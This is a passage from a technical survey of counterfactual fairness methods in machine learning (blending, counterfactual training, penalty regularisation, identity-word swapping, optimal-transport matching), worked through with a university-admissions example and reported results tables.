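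Appending all of U puts both X₁ and U₁ in the representation, and their difference is A. A linear model could therefore reconstruct the applicant's real preparation, including the two points from better schools, and would do so whenever this improved accuracy. The predictor would still formally satisfy the definition, which holds X₁ fixed and treats U as unchanged. In practice, though, exempting the choice of courses would have let back in the advantage that the university wanted to exclude. The representation would also change if a program inferred U from the altered record. With A = 1, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 4, it would infer U₁ = 0 instead of 1. Leaving U₁ out avoids both problems in this example but loses some information.

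Zuo and colleagues tested the path-dependent version on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. They exempted either education or work class (the type of employer). The results below are for logistic regression with counterfactuals from the simpler of their two causal models.

| Method | Accuracy, work class exempt | Average gap | Accuracy, education exempt | Average gap |
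|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 81.4% | 0.234 | 81.4% | 0.188 |
| Non-descendants only | 76.0% | not reported | 76.0% | not reported |
| Mixed representation | 79.5% | 0.013 | 79.5% | 0.013 |

The unconstrained model's gap was also 0.234 with no exemption. Under this causal model, therefore, almost none of sex's influence on the prediction depends on work class, and about a fifth depends on education. Exempting either feature changed the mixed representation's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points under both causal models. The mixed representation's accuracy advantage over non-descendants alone depended on how the causal model represented U. It was about 3.5 percentage points here but only 0.7 under the second model, which splits U into two parts.

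The results for law students, with sex again protected, are less convincing. With the earlier average exempt, the gap under the second causal model was 0.069 for the mixed representation, only about a ninth smaller than the 0.078 for a model with no fairness requirement. Zuo and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their method satisfies the path-dependent criterion in every case.

### Why the measured gap is not zero

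In the simulation, where the true equations were available, Zuo and colleagues measured a gap of 0.000. On the census and law school records, the mixed representation's average gap ranged from about 0.01 to 0.11. The theorem assumes the causal model is known exactly, but for real records Zuo and colleagues had to estimate it with variational autoencoders. As in FairLearning, the encoders for this method infer U without using the outcome.

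The proof requires the encoder and decoder to be exact inverses. If the encoder maps a record to u, and the decoder maps u to a counterfactual record, encoding that record must return the same u. Autoencoders do this only approximately, because they compress records and training pulls their codes towards the prior.

Suppose the university's encoder returns 0.8 × (X − 2A), a shrunken version of diligence, and its decoder correctly adds 2 points for better schools. The applicant with X = 1 and A = 0 gets a code of 0.8, counterfactual preparation of 2.8 and a representation of (1.9, 0.8). When the generated record, X = 2.8 with A = 1, goes through the encoder, it gets a code of 0.64 and a representation of (1.72, 0.64). The best linear predictor outputs 2.5 for the first representation and 2.1 for the second, so the measured gap is 0.4. The predictor is nevertheless exactly fair, because the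 applicant's true counterfactual preparation is 3, not 2.8, and a record with X = 3 and A = 1 has the same representation as the original, (1.9, 0.8).

The measured gap can also be too low, which is more worrying. Suppose an encoder and decoder undo each other perfectly but put the benefit of better schools at 1.5 points instead of 2. The applicant's generated counterfactual then has X = 2.5, the real and generated records both lead to (1.75, 1), and the measured gap is zero. But the true counterfactual record, with X = 3, leads to (2.25, 1.5). The code is again U + 0.5A, whose true gap is about 1.04. A gap measured with generated counterfactuals therefore partly reflects how consistent the autoencoder is with itself, so a low value does not show that the causal model is right.

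The same caution applies to the predictor that uses only non-descendants of A. Zuo and colleagues report no gap for it because, they argue, the gap must be zero. But on real records, its estimate of U also comes from an encoder that receives descendants of A, so the gap can be positive. Guldogan and colleagues measured the gap of a predictor based on U after adding noise to U, and found an average of 0.087 on the law school data.

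## Averaging the real and counterfactual predictions

A mixed representation requires a new predictor, which is not always practical, for example when a university buys its grade predictor from a company that will not retrain it. Plug-in blending leaves the existing predictor unchanged. Zhou and colleagues run it twice, once on a person's real features and once on their counterfactual features, and average the two outputs. If the counterfactuals are correct, the average is fair whatever the original predictor. If the original is also the best unconstrained predictor, no fair predictor is more accurate than the average.

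### The procedure

The method needs a trained predictor f, a counterfactual generator and each group's share of the population, p(0) and p(1). For a person with features x and attribute a, it runs as follows:

1. Generate x′, the features the person would have had with the other attribute value, a′.
2. Compute both predictions, f(x, a) and f(x′, a′).
3. Output p(a) f(x, a) + p(a′) f(x′, a′).

The weight on each prediction depends only on the attribute value, whether that value is real or counterfactual. At the university, the prediction for the A = 0 version of an applicant always has a weight of 0.75. The best unconstrained predictor, 2X − 2A, gives the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 a prediction of 2, and their counterfactual, with A = 1 and X = 3, a prediction of 4. The blended prediction is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5.

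For a yes-or-no outcome, the method averages probabilities. Suppose a predictor gives an applicant a 60% chance of passing the first year with A = 0 and an 80% chance with A = 1. The weighted average is 65% in both worlds. If the university admits anyone above 70%, it rejects this applicant in both worlds. Using the original predictor, it would have admitted them only if A = 1.

Zhou and colleagues present the method for an attribute with two values, but it extends to more. The predictor runs once for each value, and the output is the sum of the predictions, each multiplied by its group's share. Like the mixed representation, the method needs the person's own attribute, because the generator requires it. Guldogan and colleagues note that the method also needs the group shares, which their method for sets of possible outcomes does not need.

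### Why any starting predictor becomes fair

In the world where the same person's attribute is a′, their real features are x′ and their counterfactual features are x, so the procedure outputs p(a′) f(x′, a′) + p(a) f(x, a). These are the same two terms in the other order, so the output is the same in both worlds for any f.

The starting predictor does affect accuracy. Blending the university's least-squares line on preparation alone gives the applicant above the same prediction in both worlds, about 2.07. But the blended prediction is about 1.57U + 0.5, where U is diligence, instead of 2U + 0.5, and its excess risk is 0.93 instead of 0.75.

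The additional 0.18 is smaller than the line's excess risk of 0.43 before blending because part of that 0.43 came from errors in opposite directions for the two versions of an applicant, which averaging cancels. Under squared loss and the university's assumptions, starting from a flawed predictor instead of the optimal one can never raise the blended predictor's risk by more than the flawed predictor's excess risk.

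The proof requires an exact generator and a single counterfactual for each person. An inexact generator leaves a gap that depends on its errors and on how sharply f responds to the features. If each person has a range of possible counterfactuals, there is no single x′ to use, so Generali Lince and colleagues average predictions by rank instead.

### Why the group shares are the best weights

Under exact recovery, a fair point predictor depends only on U, so finding the most accurate one means finding the best number c to predict for each value u of U.

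Take all the people who share a particular u. Because A and U are independent, the two groups have the same shares among these people as in the whole population, p(0) and p(1). Let m₀ and m₁ be the groups' expected outcomes at this u. Under squared loss, the expected loss from predicting c is

p(0)(c − m₀)² + p(1)(c − m₁)² + a term that does not depend on c

The derivative with respect to c is 2c − 2[p(0)m₀ + p(1)m₁], which equals zero at

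c = p(0)m₀ + p(1)m₁

The same weighted average, m, also minimizes the expected cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no outcome. That loss is −m log c − (1 − m) log(1 − c), which is smallest at c = m.

The features and the attribute together determine u, so m₀ and m₁ are the best unconstrained predictor's outputs for the two versions of the person. The best c is therefore the blended prediction. For applicants with U = 1, the loss is 0.75(c − 2)² + 0.25(c − 4)², which reaches its minimum of 0.75 at c = 2.5.

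Averaging is optimal for squared and cross-entropy loss because the mean minimises the expected value of both. Other losses can have a different best prediction. If the university wanted to minimise the average absolute error, and grades had no noise, the best fair prediction for these applicants would be 2, the grade that three quarters of them earn.

The weighted average of m₀ and m₁ is also the expected outcome given U alone. Plug-in blending therefore has the same ideal result as a flexible model trained on U or on the mixed representation, which also gave this applicant 2.5. Predicting from U requires modeling how the outcome depends on U, which can be complicated, while blending requires only an ordinary model of the outcome given the features and the attribute. In Zuo and colleagues' simulation, a quadratic regression on X fits the outcome exactly, and blending its predictions gives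 the best fair predictor, whereas a regression on the background variables would have to reproduce a sine and a cosine.

### When A and U are related

The proof of optimality assumed that A and U are independent, though the proof of fairness did not. Guldogan and colleagues call this assumption standard in work on counterfactual fairness, but the way people enter a dataset can break it. Suppose students from less well-funded schools rarely apply to the university unless they are diligent. Less diligent applicants would then come disproportionately from the better-funded schools.

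The best weights for people with background variables u are the group shares among those people, p(a | u). Suppose half of the applicants with U = −1 attended better-funded schools, while the share among all applicants is still a quarter. The expected grades for applicants with U = −1 are −2 with A = 0 and 0 with A = 1. Weighting these by the overall shares gives a prediction of −1.5, while weighting by the shares within this group gives −1. Both predictions are fair, but for these applicants the first has an excess risk of 1.25 and the second 1.0.

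Using p(a | u) takes more work because it requires estimating how the group shares vary with U. It also requires an explicit value of U, which plug-in blending doesn't otherwise need if the generator converts features directly.

The overall shares can also be wrong even when A and U are independent. If the university's records overstate the share of applicants from better-funded schools as 40%, the blended prediction becomes 2U + 0.8. It is still fair, but the excess risk rises from 0.75 to 0.84.

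### The price of exact fairness

The excess risk of the best fair predictor is the price of exact counterfactual fairness. No fair predictor can have a lower one. For squared loss, a short calculation gives its size. Let D be m₁ − m₀, the difference that group membership makes to the expected outcome at a given u. The blended prediction is p(1)D away from the expected outcome of people with A = 0, and p(0)D away from that of people with A = 1. Squaring these errors and weighting them by the group shares gives

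p(0) p(1)² D² + p(1) p(0)² D² = p(0) p(1) D²

For an attribute coded 0 or 1, p(0)p(1) is its variance. Averaging over U gives Zhou and colleagues' formula:

price = Var(A) × E[(m₁ − m₀)²]

At the university, Var(A) is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and the two expected grades always differ by 2, so the excess risk is 0.1875 × 4 = 0.75. Equal weights would give the applicant with U = 1 a prediction of 3 instead of 2.5. This is equally fair but raises the excess risk to 1.0. With equal weights, the error is one point for everyone, while weighting by group shares produces errors of 0.5 points for the larger group and 1.5 for the smaller one.

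The difference becomes extreme when one group is very small. If only 1% of applicants came from better-funded schools, the added error, averaged over all applicants, would fall to about 0.04. But the predictions for those few applicants would be 1.98 points too low, almost the whole effect of their schooling. The average added error can therefore be small even when predictions for one group become much less accurate.

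The error that fairness adds depends on how A affects the outcome at a given U, not on how much A changes the features. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, race affects the choice of car but not the number of accidents, so D is zero and fairness adds no error. In Zuo and colleagues' simulation, Var(A) is 0.24 and the mean squared difference in outcomes is about 1.88. Multiplying these gives the minimum error for a fair predictor, 0.45.

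D is also the difference between the best unconstrained predictor's outputs for the two versions of a person, so its absolute value is that predictor's prediction gap. A modeller with a good unconstrained predictor and a reliable generator can therefore estimate how much fairness will increase the error before building a fair predictor. The formula squares each gap before averaging, so the average gap is not enough for this estimate. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, X = U + A and the outcome is X³ + U + noise. The average gap is 4, whose square is 16, but the mean squared gap is 43, because A changes some people's predictions much more than others'. With the university's group shares, the increase in error would be about 8, while a calculation from the average gap would give 3.

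For cross-entropy loss, averaging the predictions raises the expected loss by I(A; Y | U), the mutual information between the attribute and the outcome given the background variables. It measures how much a person's group would reveal about their outcome to someone who already knew U. The excess loss for one person is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true outcome probabilities in their group to the averaged ones. Averaging this divergence over both groups and all values of U gives the mutual information.

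For the applicants whose chance of passing is 60% with A = 0 and 80% with A = 1, the blended chance is 65%. The divergence is about 0.005 for the A = 0 group and 0.054 for the A = 1 group. The average divergence, weighted by the group shares, is about 0.018 in natural-log units. The smaller group, A = 1, again has the larger divergence.

### Training on counterfactual copies

Ordinary training uses only real people's features, but blending also requires the model to predict from generated features. If the generator is exact and A and U are independent, this causes no difficulty, because the generated features follow the other group's real distribution. An imperfect generator can produce features unlike any in the training data, and the model may predict badly for them.

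Zhou and colleagues' remedy is counterfactual risk minimization, which adds a counterfactual copy of each person to the training data. The copy has the generated features x′ and the other attribute value a′, but it keeps the person's original outcome y. The model minimises the total loss

ℓ(f(x, a), y) + ℓ(f(x′, a′), y)

over all people, where ℓ is squared or cross-entropy loss. A developer can train a model from scratch on the enlarged data or fine-tune an existing one. The model then serves as the starting predictor for plug-in blending.

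A fair predictor has to give an applicant and their counterfactual copy the same output, and labelling the copy with the applicant's original outcome moves the model towards the right output. This label can differ from what similar real applicants earn. For example, an applicant with A = 0, X = 1 and a grade of 2 has a copy with A = 1, X = 3 and a grade of 2, although real applicants with A = 1 and X = 3 earn 4 on average.

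Among 100 applicants with U = 1, on average 75 have A = 0 and a mean grade of 2, while 25 have A = 1 and a mean grade of 4. After copying, the training data contain 100 rows with A = 0 and X = 1 (75 real applicants and 25 copies of applicants with A = 1) and 100 rows with A = 1 and X = 3 (25 real applicants and 75 copies of applicants with A = 0). Both sets have a mean grade of 2.5, so a model that fits them predicts 2.5 in both worlds. For the whole university, linear regression on the enlarged data gives 2X − 4A + 0.5, which equals 2U + 0.5, instead of 2X − 2A.

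With exact counterfactuals and a sufficiently flexible model, this training has the same optimum as blending, even without a fairness constraint. Zhou and colleagues prove the result for predictors already restricted to be fair. Such a predictor gives a person and their copy the same output, and the two share a label, so adding the copies doubles the loss without changing which predictor minimizes it.

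Training on the copies also works when A and U are related. Among applicants with U = −1 in the earlier example, half the rows for each version would come from each group, so the model would learn the correct prediction of −1 without an estimate of p(a | u). Averaging the model's outputs afterwards would not change this prediction, because both would already be −1.

The attribute must change along with the features. The objective Zhou and colleagues state keeps the attribute at its original value, but their proof and experiments switch it. Without the switch, an applicant with U = −1, A = 0 and a grade of −2 would have a copy with X = 1 and A = 0. The model could not distinguish this copy from a real applicant with U = 1, whose grade would be about 2.

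Training on counterfactual copies does not guarantee fairness, because a model that is too simple or has too little data may still give the two versions of a person different predictions. A gap remained when Zuo and colleagues added counterfactual people to their training data. Averaging the trained model's predictions for the two versions removes any remaining gap, as long as the generator produces exact counterfactuals.

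### Combining four predictions

Plug-in blending changes the attribute and the features together. An older adjustment also changes each of them separately. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2023), in *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness*, modify an existing predictor in two steps, without retraining it. They first average its predictions over both attribute values while holding the features fixed:

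g(x) = p(0) f(x, 0) + p(1) f(x, 1)

The second step averages g over the real and counterfactual features, again with the group shares as weights. The result combines four predictions, one for each pairing of the two feature sets with the two attribute values. This step is plug-in blending with g as the starting predictor, so the result is counterfactually fair for any f when the counterfactuals are exact.

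For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1, the best unconstrained predictor gives the following outputs:

| Features | With A = 0 | With A = 1 | Average by group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| X = 3 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |

The final prediction is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 5.5 = 2.5, the same as with two predictions. The two methods give the same result whenever the predictor is the sum of one term for the features and another for the attribute, such as 2X − 2A.

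Plug-in blending and the four-prediction formula can differ when a feature's effect on the prediction depends on the group. Suppose each point of preparation adds an extra point to grades for applicants from better-funded schools, so that the best unconstrained predictor is 2X − 2A + AX. The applicant's two versions then have expected grades of 2 and 7, and plug-in blending gives 3.25. The four-prediction formula gives 2.875, which raises the excess risk for applicants with U = 1 by 0.14. The increase comes from the formula's two extra predictions, which describe people whose diligence differs from this applicant's. The applicant has a diligence of 1, while someone with X = 1 and A = 1 has a diligence of −1, and someone with X = 3 and A = 0 has a diligence of 3.

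Wang, Sridhar and Blei had a different purpose from Zhou and colleagues. They consider algorithms that learn from past decisions, such as those on bail or lending, and want to stay as close to the historical data as fairness permits. Their first step gives what they call equal counterfactual opportunity, and the second gives counterfactual fairness. *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, called the second result affirmative action because it compensates for historical disadvantages that have affected the features.

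That version also contains an optimality theorem, but it concerns how close the distribution of the final predictions stays to that of the predictions after the first step, not their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues add that the optimality results assume the other features are independent of the protected attribute. This assumption fails at the university, where better schools raise preparation.

### Flipping only the attribute

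Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, use a simpler average that needs no causal model. CAFP, short for Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions, runs a classifier with both values of the attribute, leaves the features unchanged and takes the plain mean:

f̂(x) = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

This is the first step of the four-prediction method, with equal weights in place of the group shares. The 2019 paper had already averaged over the attribute in this way, although Arévalo and Oliva present CAFP as, to their knowledge, the first method of its kind. CAFP is practical because it works with a closed commercial scoring service and doesn't require knowing which group a person belongs to. Their example is a lender that buys credit scores from another company and cannot retrain the model.

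In the university example, CAFP widens the gap between an applicant's real and counterfactual predictions from 2 to 4. For the applicant with X = 1, the predictions are 2 with A = 0 and 0 with A = 1, so CAFP gives 1. At a better-funded school, the same applicant would have X = 3 and predictions of 6 and 4, so CAFP would give 5. The gap widens because averaging over A, like omitting it, loses the −2A term that had offset part of the better schools' advantage. CAFP's excess risk is 1.0, the same as for equal-weight blending with true counterfactuals, which leaves no gap.

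CAFP can also narrow the gap. If the predictor were X + 2A, both terms would favour applicants from better-funded schools and the gap would be 4. The CAFP score would be X + 1, which reduces the gap to 2. The direction of the change depends on whether the predictor's direct use of A adds to the influence of the features or offsets it, and without a causal model the user may not know which.

Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that they use "counterfactual" in a purely operational sense and that indirect effects of the attribute remain. They say they aim mainly for fairness between groups. They prove that if the features are statistically independent of A, then CAFP scores are too, and so satisfy demographic parity. That condition excludes any feature whose distribution differs between groups, which would rule out most applications for which people want counterfactual fairness.

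Even when the condition holds, the scores may not be counterfactually fair. For example, a feature that equals U in one group and −U in the other can be independent of A, but a score that increases with this feature changes when a person's group changes. If A has no effect on the features, x′ equals x, and CAFP becomes plug-in blending with equal weights. It is then exactly fair, although weighting by the group shares would usually be more accurate.

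Another of their results bounds the remaining difference in error rates between groups by half the average change in prediction from flipping A. This bound cannot be right in general. If a model ignores A, flipping A changes nothing, so the bound is zero and CAFP leaves every prediction as it was. The model can still have different error rates for the two groups, because features like preparation carry information about A.

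Arévalo and Oliva tested CAFP with three kinds of classifier on census incomes (with sex as the protected attribute), criminal reoffending (race) and German credit records (age). The table gives the results for logistic regression before and after CAFP. The difference in positive rates is the gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions. The difference in error rates is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The table shows the absolute value of each difference.

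| Data | Accuracy | Difference in positive rates | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84.6% → 84.3% | 0.187 → 0.116 | 0.096 → 0.008 |
| Reoffending | 66.6% → 66.5% | 0.236 → 0.163 | 0.203 → 0.131 |
| German credit | 74.2% → 73.8% | 0.107 → 0.051 | 0.096 → 0.032 |

Both differences fell in all nine combinations of data and classifier, and accuracy dropped by at most about 0.6 percentage points. On the census data, a competing method that adjusts decision thresholds to equalise error rates reduced the second difference further, to 0.002, but lowered accuracy to 81.9%.

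The improvement depended heavily on the classifier. For a random forest on the census data, the difference in positive rates fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. A CAFP score depends only on features other than recorded sex, so the remaining difference comes entirely through them. The same is true for logistic regression, where more than 60% of the original difference remained.

One reported figure is hard to reconcile with the others. When Arévalo and Oliva flipped each person's recorded sex in the census data and used only that prediction, the difference in positive rates was 0.178, compared with 0.116 after averaging. Logistic regression adds a fixed amount to its internal score for one sex, and flipping the recorded sex gives that amount to the other sex instead. If averaging the two predictions reduces the difference between the groups, using only the flipped prediction should reduce it further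 or reverse it, but most of the difference came back.

None of these tests generated the features a person would have had in the other group. They measured differences between groups, so they don't show whether CAFP brought any individual's real and counterfactual predictions closer together.

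## Penalising the gap between the two predictions during training

Plug-in blending closes the gap completely, so it always costs the full price of exact fairness, which at the university is an excess risk of 0.75. A modeller might prefer to accept a small gap in return for a smaller loss of accuracy. Penalty training offers that choice. It fits a predictor f by minimising

average prediction loss + λ × average distance between f(x, a) and f(x′, a′)

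The weight λ (lambda) can be zero or any positive number. Zero gives ordinary training, and larger values push the two predictions closer together. The distance between them is usually the absolute gap or its square. Training requires a counterfactual for each person in the data, but the finished predictor runs once on a new person's real features and needs no generator.

### How the weight trades accuracy for fairness

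The effect of λ has a simple formula for squared loss and a squared gap, if the counterfactuals are exact, A and U are independent, and the model is flexible enough. Take the people who share one value of U. Let p be the share with A = 1, m₀ and m₁ the two groups' expected outcomes, and D = m₁ − m₀ the gap of the best unconstrained predictor. Training chooses predictions f₀ and f₁ for the two versions of a person to minimise

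(1 − p)(f₀ − m₀)² + p(f₁ − m₁)² + λ(f₁ − f₀)²

Write g for the remaining gap, f₁ − f₀. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

(1 − p)(f₀ − m₀) = λg and p(m₁ − f₁) = λg

The penalty therefore raises f₀ by λg/(1 − p) and lowers f₁ by λg/p. Together these changes reduce the gap by λg/(p(1 − p)), so g = D − λg/(p(1 − p)), which rearranges to

g = D × p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + λ)

This is never zero for a finite λ unless D is zero. The two conditions also keep the weighted average of f₀ and f₁ at the blended prediction. It follows that f₀ is p(D − g) above m₀ and f₁ is (1 − p)(D − g) below m₁. Squaring these errors and weighting them by the group shares gives

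excess risk = p(1 − p)(D − g)²

At the university, p(1 − p) is 0.1875 and D is 2. The table shows the predictions for an applicant with U = 1.

| λ | Prediction with A = 0 | Prediction with A = 1 | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1875 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.42 | 2.74 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Plug-in blending | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

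Halving the gap adds a quarter as much error as closing it completely. A modeller with exact counterfactuals could get the same predictions without retraining, by moving each unconstrained prediction part of the way towards the blended one.

The same λ can produce different degrees of fairness on different data. If only 1% of applicants came from better-funded schools, λ = 0.1875 would leave a gap of 0.1 instead of 1, because large errors on so few applicants would add little to the average loss.

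Penalising the absolute gap instead subtracts the same amount, λ/(2p(1 − p)), from every gap, down to a minimum of zero. At the university, λ = 0.75 would close the gap completely.

These results assume that the predictor takes A as an input. Several of the designs below leave it out, which can make predictions less accurate. A line fitted to preparation alone, with slope b, has a gap of 2b, so the penalty can reduce the gap only by flattening the line. With λ = 0.1875, the slope falls from 1.57 to 1.1. The gap is then 2.2 and the excess risk 0.82, both higher than with plug-in blending. As λ grows, the line approaches the constant prediction, whose excess risk is 4.75.

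### Swapping identity words

Counterfactuals are unusually easy to generate for text classifiers, because a program can replace one word with another. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied models that detect toxic comments, meaning comments that are rude or disrespectful and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

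Here the protected attribute is the group a comment mentions, not the group its author belongs to. This avoids the question of what it would mean to change a person's race, but makes the criterion narrower than counterfactual fairness for people.

Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x′ is the comment with its identity words replaced at random, and g is the logit, the log of the odds that the comment is toxic. During training, each comment gets one new random replacement at a time.

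Garg and colleagues trained neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured fairness on comments from another forum, where identity words were more common. They used 35 identity words in training and held out 12 others. They also tested two alternatives. One replaces every identity word with the same placeholder, and the other adds copies of comments with the identity words swapped and the original label kept, much like counterfactual risk minimization. The gaps below are for non-toxic comments of at most ten words. The last two columns show the average difference between identity words in the share of toxic comments and the share of non-toxic comments classified correctly.

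| Method | Gap, training words | Gap, held-out words | Difference, toxic | Difference, non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

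The penalty nearly closed the gap for the words it was trained on, while the swapped copies barely reduced it. For the held-out words, even the strongest penalty removed only about a sixth of the gap. A developer therefore needs a fairly complete list of identity words.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. For every method, the chance that the model scored a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one was between 96.2% and 96.4%. But this figure comes from the Wikipedia test set, where fewer comments contain identity words, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on the comments that the penalty affects most. Among comments with identity words, the models with small gaps correctly classified more of the non-toxic comments but fewer of the toxic ones.

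Some of those misses occurred because the swap should have changed the prediction. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that giving both sentences similar predictions can harm the more vulnerable group. They found 83 toxic comments that the baseline classified correctly and the model with λ = 5 did not. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. The penalised model corrected 20 of the baseline's errors, none of which involved asymmetric counterfactuals.

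They expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among non-toxic comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to those. This made little difference on toxic comments, where the gap still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, close to the 0.010 with the full penalty. This is probably because the network turns each word into a list of numbers before it considers the context. Penalising the gap on non-toxic comments made these lists nearly the same for all identity words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.25 in the baseline, so the network could hardly tell the words apart in toxic comments either.

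Word swaps also miss counterfactuals that require changing several words together. For example, turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple" takes two coordinated replacements. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) instead uses a language model to rewrite the whole text, following an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The paper uses these rewrites to find non-toxic texts that a classifier wrongly flags, and names logit pairing as one possible remedy.

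### Penalising only the direct effect

Credit applications have no words to swap, and a lender may not be allowed to ask for an applicant's protected attribute A. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*, designed a penalty for this setting. It uses A during training but not for predictions, and it generates no counterfactual features.

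The method has a narrower aim than the definition by Kusner and colleagues. It targets the controlled direct effect, which is the change in the expected outcome when A changes and all the features stay fixed:

E[Y | A = 1, X] − E[Y | A = 0, X]

A can still influence the prediction through the features, so Di Stefano and colleagues ask modellers to choose only features that are acceptable in themselves. For a financial decision where race is protected, they would accept income but not blood pressure.

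Leaving A out of a model does not remove its direct effect, because the model can reconstruct that effect from features that are correlated with A. The method detects this by comparing people from different groups who have the same propensity score, the probability of belonging to the group A = 1 given their features. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's propensity score.
2. Regress the real outcomes on the score and on A. The part that depends on A estimates the direct effect.
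3. Move the two groups' expected outcomes halfway towards each other, so that the direct effect disappears. This gives a corrected target.
4. Train the predictor on the features alone. At every iteration, regress its current predictions on the score and A in the same way. Penalise any dependence on A, and any dependence on the score that is stronger than in the corrected target.

Using a single score instead of all the features makes the repeated regressions fast, but it requires assuming that the direct effect is roughly the same for everyone with the same score.

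The method also assumes that no unobserved factor influences both the features and the outcome. This assumption fails in the university example, because diligence raises both preparation and grades. Among applicants with equal preparation, those from better-funded schools are less diligent and earn grades two points lower. The regression would estimate a direct effect of −2, although in the true equations schools affect grades only through preparation. The corrected target would be 2X − 1 for everyone, which is the same formula as CAFP's and has the same gap of 4.

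The penalty worked as intended on simulated data that met the assumptions. The data described 100,000 people with 16 features, including two that depended on A but had no effect on the outcome. As λ increased, a logistic regression's weights on these two features approached zero, and its other weights approached the values used to generate the data.

Di Stefano and colleagues then tested the penalty on census incomes, with sex as the protected attribute, and on the bank records of 71,809 credit customers, with age as the protected attribute. The table shows results without the penalty and with λ = 0.975, in a version of the objective that weights the prediction loss by 1 − λ. Performance means accuracy for the census data and, for the credit data, precision (the share of approved customers who did not default).

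| Data and model | Performance | Difference in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Census, boosted trees | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Credit, boosted trees | 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

The boosted trees on the credit data had the largest improvement in fairness but also the largest loss, seven points of precision. Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that logistic regression was too simple to reconstruct the direct effect from the other features, so the penalty had little to remove. These figures compare groups, so they do not show how much an individual's prediction would change if their sex or age were different.

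### Pairing people across groups

Another way to avoid writing a causal model is to match each person with real people from the other group and penalise differences between their predictions. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, choose the matches by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of a match is the squared distance between the two people's features, and every member of both groups must be matched. When the groups differ in size, one person can have several partners with different weights. The penalty is

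λ × weighted average of |f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)|²

where x′ now belongs to a real member of the other group.

With a single feature, the optimal matching pairs people by rank. At the university, it pairs an applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 with one who has A = 1 and X = 3, because each is one standard deviation above their group's mean. This match gives the true counterfactual without using any equations. De Lara and colleagues prove that, for continuous features with finite variance, the match is correct if the causal model is linear with additive errors and A is independent of U. It is also correct for some non-linear models, including those where the map from real to counterfactual features is the gradient of a convex function.

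Many models fall outside this class. In one of their examples, the first feature is U₁ and the second is A × U₁² + U₂. The true counterfactual keeps the first feature fixed and shifts the second by an amount that depends on the first, which no optimal transport map of this kind does. The matching also fails if a feature equals U in one group and −U in the other. Both groups then have the same distribution, so the optimal plan pairs people with equal features, but the true counterfactual reverses the sign.

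The independence of A and U matters just as much. Suppose applicants from better-funded schools were on average half a point less diligent than the others. The groups' mean preparation would then differ by 1.5 points instead of 2, so matching would underestimate the effect of better schools by half a point.

De Lara and colleagues point out that the method can be abused. They prove that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity has a gap of zero under some matching. For example, a predictor that outputs U for one group and −U for the other has no gap if each applicant is matched with someone from the other group who has the opposite diligence. A company could choose the matching to suit its model and then declare the model fair. The researchers conclude that practitioners must be able to justify the matching they use.

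They also prove that the training procedure is consistent. For linear predictors with bounded weights, features and outcomes, and a sufficiently smooth loss, the penalised loss of the trained predictor approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows. This guarantee takes the transport matches as given, so if they differ from the true counterfactuals, more data will not correct the difference.

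Their experiments cover census incomes, criminal reoffending, law school grades and local crime rates, and they report that the procedure behaves as expected. But their fairness test is rather lenient for numerical outcomes. A person passes if the gap is below a tolerance for at least 90% of the weight of their matches. The tolerance is half the average difference between two randomly chosen people's outcomes, which is more than half a standard deviation for normally distributed outcomes.

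De Lara and colleagues built on an earlier penalty by Russell and colleagues, who took counterfactuals from one or more given causal models and penalised only the part of the gap above a chosen tolerance. A squared penalty is smoother, which makes training easier, but it also penalises gaps too small to matter.

### Generating the affected features

Ma and colleagues train a neural network to generate the features a particular person would have had if A had been different, rather than pairing existing people as transport does. To use their method, the Generative Counterfactual Fairness Network (GCFN), the modeller has to sort the features into those that A may affect and those that it does not, but needs no equations or knowledge of how the affected features influence each other.

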